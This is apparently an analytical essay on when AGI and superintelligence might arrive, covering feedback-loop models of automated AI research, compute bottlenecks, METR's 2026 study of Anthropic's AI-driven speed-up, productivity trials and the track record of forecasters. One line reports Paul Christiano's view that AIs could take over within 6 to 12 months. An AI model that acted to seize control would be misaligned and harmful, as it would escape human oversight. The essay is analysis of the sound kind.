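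Critics can reply that the barriers that fell were the ones with tests, which developers can train for. Nobody has a quick test for whether an agent would improve over a year in a job, or whether its research questions are any good. Before any model had solved ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, who helped build it, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not prove AGI had arrived, but that failing it was good evidence that AGI had not arrived.

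The reply is a good reason not to declare AGI based on a benchmark, but a much weaker reason to think AGI is far away. If nobody can measure an ability, there is no evidence that progress on it is slow either. Critics could also keep naming new barriers whatever AI achieved. Chollet avoids this by publishing each test before models can pass it and acknowledging the result when they do.

### From a missing idea to a date

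Even if scaling current methods is not enough, AGI could come soon because researchers are also looking for new methods. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas, but it expected rapid progress in AI reasoning in 2026.

The wait would depend on how many ideas are missing and how often they arrive. The transformer dates from 2017 and reasoning models from 2024. The table assumes that advances of this importance arrive at random, once every seven years on average, and that each one supplies something AGI needs. It gives the chance of having all the missing ideas within five or ten years, and repeats the calculation for one advance every three years, since far more people and money now go into the search.

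| Ideas missing | One every 7 years: within 5 years | Within 10 years | One every 3 years: within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 76% | 81% | 96% |
| Two | 16% | 42% | 50% | 85% |
| Three | 4% | 17% | 23% | 65% |

Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032, seven years after the essay, at less than one in 1,000. The table shows that a chance that low requires assuming at least six missing ideas, if one advance comes every seven years on average. Two past advances are a poor basis for that rate, and one hard idea could take much longer than the average. But Bouchard also says of learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved", which is a reason for a wide range of dates, not for near-certainty that AGI will take more than seven years.

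## From automated AI research to superintelligence

Premise 4 of the argument from scaling is that AGI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow soon. Better AI does more research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. Whether superintelligence would follow soon depends on which effect is stronger.

### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

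In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) isolate the feedback loop by imagining an AI company whose AI can do all of its research but which gets no more chips. Progress must then come from software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the programs built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, and these improve the software further.

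Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, or three months' work for two researchers, and the third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months' work for four. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Their total never exceeds eight months, so in theory efficiency would become infinite by then.

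The dividing line is a doubling of the papers needed. Eth and Davidson express the same idea as a ratio, the returns to software research:

*r* = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the work ever done on the problem. Software "doubles" when it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Once AI supplies the effort, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and stays exponential if it is exactly 1. The table shows one case with *r* above 1 and one with *r* below 1, both starting from a doubling time of 30 days.

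| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 35% longer | 37% shorter |
| First five doublings (days) | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 300 days | 73 days |
| What the formula gives next | A sixth doubling that takes over four months | Infinity on day 81 |

AI capability cannot become infinite in practice, because there is a limit to how much intelligence any program can get out of a given set of chips. Progress would still be fast in the slower case. Eth and Davidson estimate that if AI could already do all the research, the first year of that case would bring roughly as much progress as a recent year has, even with no new hardware.

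### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth of the human research workforce with the improvement in software. The best data come from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from this figure and adjusts it for automated research on fixed hardware.

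| Step | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows a more capable model | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after pretraining improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware offer easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 per cent chance that progress would speed up, at least at first. The result depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The same steps give 0.6 without the second row and 0.8 without the third, so dropping either one would turn the central case from an explosion into a slowdown. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

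The initial pace of progress matters as much as *r*. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would then improve 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. An eightfold speedup would cut the software doubling time from three months to 11 days.

They also account for duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel. With their central values, this means each early doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and *r* drops below 1 once software is a sixth of the way to its limits. In the central case, most of the rapid progress therefore comes from the initial jump rather than the explosion itself. Over the whole range of inputs, their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress in a single year,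 and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They assume that nobody pauses the research to understand it or check that it is safe.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as time to think. A company with a million automated researchers and the same number of chips would have a long queue for the chips. How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If labour and compute are equally important to begin with, a standard formula is

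research pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times the square root of compute. At zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. The table holds compute fixed and shows how many times faster research becomes. The 900-fold case is Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation (30 × 30), without any allowance for duplicated work.

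| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small difference in the elasticity of substitution barely matters while AI multiplies research labour by ten, but it determines the outcome once the multiple is much larger. At an elasticity of 0.8, the pace of research has a ceiling, and the feedback loop weakens long before the pace reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so their model has no such ceiling.

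Eth and Davidson reply that compute for experiments isn't really fixed, because as software improves, a given experiment needs fewer operations and the same chips can run more experiments. This argument works well for experiments of a constant size, but less well if the informative experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, as Davidson and Houlden think many are. Eth and Davidson also report interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent, which implies that compute matters less than labour. But the researchers were guessing about having a tenth of the chips, which is weak evidence about the effect of having 900 times the labour. Abundant labour could also reduce waste, for example by catching bugs before a long run starts.

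Training time is a separate limit, because a new generation of models can take months to train no matter how many researchers a developer has. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but each generation would then improve less. Davidson and Houlden included this tradeoff in a version of their model and reached broadly the same conclusion.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a slow transition in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, which requires factories, power stations and chips as well as software. According to Davidson and Houlden, they doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that would be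 about a year of progress at the recent rate. After that, AI would improve only as fast as people and machines could build hardware.

The history of the field gives this view some support. The numbers of researchers and chips grew together over the years used to estimate *r*, so part of the improvement credited to researchers may have come from chips. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments for compute and hardware scale cut *r* from 4 to 1.7 for this reason, and a somewhat larger cut would put it below 1.

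### METR's study of Anthropic

Until 2026 there was almost no direct evidence on this dispute. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

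The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

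When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

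METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The compute used for experiments remains a possible cause, and Tadepalli believes it explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. But this compute was already growing before 2025, so it could explain a change of pace only if it began to grow faster.

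Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The 80 per cent figure is therefore an informed opinion, and readers have much less reason to rely on it than on the index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, however, that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

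Anthropic had given the public a lower figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

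METR's study measured people working with AI, whereas the models of an intelligence explosion begin when AI can improve itself without people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold speed-up implies something much larger, though it sounds modest beside those models, because research labour is only one input to progress.

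Cotra first separates software from hardware. If training compute is still growing at its old rate, any acceleration in effective compute must come from better methods. To double the overall growth rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before if they accounted for half of the old growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

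The next step separates labour from experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments follows its old trend, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour.

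In Cotra's account, a tenfold gain is as if every researcher could do ten days of work in one day. Cotra stresses that this is not the same as giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

The next table repeats the first two steps for other readings of METR's result. The second row uses a 1.7-fold pace instead of 1.9-fold because only 80 per cent of the increase is attributed to AI.

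| Overall pace due to AI | Labour gain if software was half of past progress | If software was two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 5.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

The tenfold figure therefore depends heavily on the twofold one. If the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is more accurate, AI has perhaps multiplied labour by two or three. The inference is also awkward for people who believe in a compute bottleneck, because the worse the bottleneck is, the more AI must already be contributing. At an elasticity of 0.8, a threefold gain in software progress would take 14 times the labour instead of nine.

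### Reported and measured speed-ups

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally put the gain from their internal models at about 12 times, close to the estimate of ten. The agreement is weaker evidence because the staff were judging their own speed, which METR has found people do badly.

In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

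METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on completion time.

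METR itself considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed the work where AI helped most. METR also had trouble timing developers who did other jobs while their agents ran.

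In its next study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same task and varied the AI model they used. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

| Evidence | Comparison | Speed with the AI |
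|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | AI against no AI | 0.84 times |
| The same developers' own estimate | AI against no AI | About 1.2 times |
| METR's later trial, returning developers | AI against no AI | 1.2 times |
| METR's later trial, new developers | AI against no AI | 1.04 times |
| METR's pilot, November 2026 | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos | Self-report | 4 times |
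| Anthropic staff, recent internal models | Self-report | About 12 times |

The pilot compares two AI models, so the 1.8-fold speedup it found for Fable 5 is on top of any speedup from Opus 4.6. Fable 5 would multiply a researcher's speed on this task by ten only if Opus 4.6 multiplied it by about 5.5, which no trial has tested. The task also suits AI unusually well, because timing is enough to grade the result and nobody has to choose what to work on.

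Outsiders doubted the self-reported gains long before they reached twelvefold. Power users at Anthropic had claimed a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold from an earlier model, and the forum user wunan didn't believe them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim as meaning that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Its author thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

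Honest survey answers can also be misleading. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes may have saved two hours compared with building it by hand, but would never have built it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asks about speed and value separately in its own survey, but still regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence.

Code output gives an estimate between those from the trials and the self-reports. Anthropic said that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, this implies a 2.8-fold gain in research output under the square-root rule. But AI tends to write longer code. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold figure by the middle of that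 range and applying the same rule gives a gain of about 2.1 times.

A two- to threefold labour gain would fit the low end of METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace. The gain may well have grown since the spring, as the staff's own estimates have. But no controlled trial yet supports a tenfold gain, and the inference from the index should carry more weight than the matching self-report.

### The AI Futures Project's revised model

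The AI Futures Project has the best-known model of how automation would feed back into AI progress. In August 2026, even with its most aggressive settings, Daniel Kokotajlo's, the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues say METR's result implies a speed-up of that size. Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026.

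By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why their model had failed. In the meantime, they revised their forecasts by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's result and by extending several simpler trends. The dates below are for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
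| Simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research gain per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the share of work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour gains | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods draw on about a year of data from one company. A fault in those data would affect several of the methods together. The earliest date also relies on the few simulations that matched an outcome to which the model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance. Because that outcome occurred, the model may be wrong, in which case those simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required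 the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is the most doubtful input. In the typical simulation that matches METR's result, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. METR's own tests of judgement suggest otherwise. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If taste lags behind, AI research will need people for longer than these dates imply.

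### From automated research to superintelligence

An early date for automated research does not by itself make an explosion likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's result as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Dividing the loop into stages, he finds that more capable AI adds much more research labour than he expected, but it is less clear whether labour can keep producing progress without more chips. Progress has already sped up about twofold without faster growth in compute, which rules out the strictest forms of the bottleneck. In the table of elasticities, this speed-up counts against values of 0.5 and below, since software would have had to speed up more than twofold, but it can't distinguish 0.8 from 1.

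Erdil and Barnett could also still be right. A year at twice the old pace adds about one extra order of magnitude of effective compute, which is the most their view allows. If progress at Anthropic stays this fast for another two years without a matching rise in compute, their limit will look too low.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI research is fully automated, it would take about six years of progress at recent rates to build an AI as far above the best human AI researcher as *AI 2027* requires. They allow perhaps four more years of such progress for superintelligence in every field. These figures come from rough guesses about how much a given increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among experts.

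| Pace after full automation | Time for ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| No faster than before | 10 years |
| Two to three times as fast, without further acceleration | 3 to 5 years |
| The fastest fifth of Davidson and Houlden's simulations | 1 year or less |

Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast after automation even if the feedback loop then fizzles. On that assumption, superintelligence would follow in three to five years. A weak version of premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend than the strong one, because it requires only a lasting increase in pace and enough room for software to improve, without *r* having to be above 1.

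It is uncertain how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning, so software could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think it could go further, because people spend little of their lives studying their own speciality and often learn from poor material. In total, they estimate that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent rate of progress. If the limit is near the bottom of that range, software improvements would run out before AI reached superintelligence in every field, and further progress would require more chips.

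## What forecasters predict and how accurate they have been

Forecast dates for AGI run from 2027 to the twenty-second century. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), found that expert forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term over five years. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate compute now centre on the 2030s. Several forecasters gave much earlier dates in November 2026, after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

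### The forecasts side by side

The table covers surveys, a forecasting website and individuals. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its date for "strong AGI" comes from a report by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that follows AI closely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Mowshowitz's own forecast and describes how others reacted to METR's findings. Patel explained a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Erdil's figures below are from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published.

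| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 50% by about 2054 |
| Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis | Early 2025 | AGI | Probably in 3 to 5 years |
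| Anthropic's Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | Quite likely in 2 to 3 years |
| Metaculus users | Around the end of 2025 | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
| The same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
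| The same group | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

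Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### What remains after matching definitions

Some of the widest gaps between forecasts come from different definitions, including the gap between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and for occupations. Metaculus users likewise expected a weaker form of general AI in October 2027, six years before they expected the strong form. To count as strong, a system must also assemble a model car, so the later date depends on robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's test leaves robotics out.

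Forecasts also make different assumptions. The Institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the Institute's probability of AGI by a given year by the 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
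| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s. Lifland and colleagues' condition has the opposite effect. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes their forecast earlier than an unconditional one would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists also predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be after it arrives. Such predictions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised an earlier report after critics pointed out that the report had presented predictions of what panelists would say as ordinary probabilities.

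Lifland and colleagues give top-expert-dominating AI roughly even odds of arriving by the start of 2028, 22 years before the Institute's date. Even if the price takes four years to fall far enough, commercial release takes another year, and the panel needs two more to be convinced, 15 of the 22 years remain unexplained.

Erdil's forecast is much closer to that of Lifland and colleagues than their headline dates of 2040 and 2027 suggest. Erdil gives AI better than any human expert about a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil argued the slower side of that debate, yet his 20 per cent is about the same chance that the Institute's experts gave AGI of arriving by 2039. The experts answered six months earlier, before METR's report.

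Forecasters who share a definition can still disagree widely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each used the same model with their own settings to forecast when the automated coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
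| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters mostly disagree about what happens if automation doesn't come soon. Their early dates are within five months of one another, but their late dates are 40 years apart.

### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also underestimated progress.

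| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
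| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel had. The only forecast that might have been too high was $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. If the odds of a correct answer double in each period, a score rises from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 14, 25 and then 40. A forecaster who saw the first step and added two points each time would have predicted 12 per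 cent instead of 40.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected time horizons to grow at close to their long-run rate until the end of the year and much more slowly after that. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months would have given 3.6 hours, and its doubling time for models since 2023 would have given 5.8. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, although even the long-run rate would have produced that in about August 2027.

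Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked for predictions of benchmark scores at the end of 2025, in which forecasters erred in both directions. The median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters underestimated the scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60 per cent forecast, 72.6 actual), and on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 forecast, 82 actual). They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks (88 forecast, 81 actual).

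The forecasters had some help from timing. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the FrontierMath answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The earlier group's median forecast was below the 24 per cent that o3 had scored by the end of that month. The later group forecast much higher scores, which turned out to be right.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it gives numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened. They calculated that, overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as that agents would be impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

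The scenario's least accurate prediction was that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The original time-horizon graph contained an error, so the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 104 per cent of the pace in the intended model and 66 per cent of the pace on the published graph.

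The overall figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Treating each prediction separately gives a higher median, 84 per cent, but they thought that method was worse. They raised their estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent in August.

The scenario begins in April 2025, and its AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching that schedule gives these dates:

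| Pace of reality | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The calculation assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, at the 65 per cent pace, slower growth in compute and staff would add about another year.

By November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as showing that one important measure, AI's acceleration of research, was five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had thought AI's acceleration of software research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of it. AI may well have improved that much in nine months, but both judgements rely on estimates of how much AI helps researchers, which are much less certain than revenue or test scores.

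### Older predictions

Many past predictions about AI were too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were also too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, had settled five prominent predictions by August. It judged correct the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It judged the other four wrong: Hinton's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

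The site selects the "loudest" claims, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The score also treats short and very long delays alike. For example, Hinton's prediction is still unfulfilled ten years later, whereas AI was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. For recent claims by company leaders, Todd suggests treating a forecast of six months as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits that rule at his own company, but not across the software industry.

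Surveys of researchers have been less wrong on average, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the results "just right" overall. Yet by then AI had not mastered the game Angry Birds, which the researchers had expected by about 2019. It could already write good school essays, which they had not expected until about 2026.

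The date experts predict for human-level AI has also barely changed between some surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, based on answers collected in 2012 and 2013. In 2026, the Institute's experts gave a date of 2050. The samples and definitions differ, but it is odd that the date changed so little over 13 years of mostly surprising progress.

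### What a track record can show

Forecasts settled within 18 months are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, since those produce results quickly. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath may be wrong about AI in general, or may be right that progress on checkable mathematics is little evidence of how well AI can do most jobs. The record isn't enough to tell which. It is strong evidence against forecasts that assumed benchmark progress would slow, but weaker evidence against a late date for AGI.

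Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. They deserve little credit for this, because people who expected AGI at very different dates made the same prediction.

An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar contrast in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI companies' revenue has since broken that pattern by growing faster than expected. But $100 billion is about 0.3 per cent of the American economy, so revenue can grow quickly for a while without visibly changing national growth.

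The median forecaster doesn't expect dramatic economic change, even if AI advances dramatically. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. In every group, the median forecast for annual American growth was 2.5 per cent. If AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expect growth of around 4 per cent and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Past forecasts can't show how accurate that prediction is, because such AI has never existed.

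Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they influence one another. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that the benefit coders got from AI was doubling every 3.6 months, but he used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. In the group's simplest model, that change delays the automated coder by about six months. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave a little weight in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research sooner than they did.

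If *k* forecasters are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about two. Most of the dramatic changes in November followed from one METR report about one company, so the correlation there is probably high.

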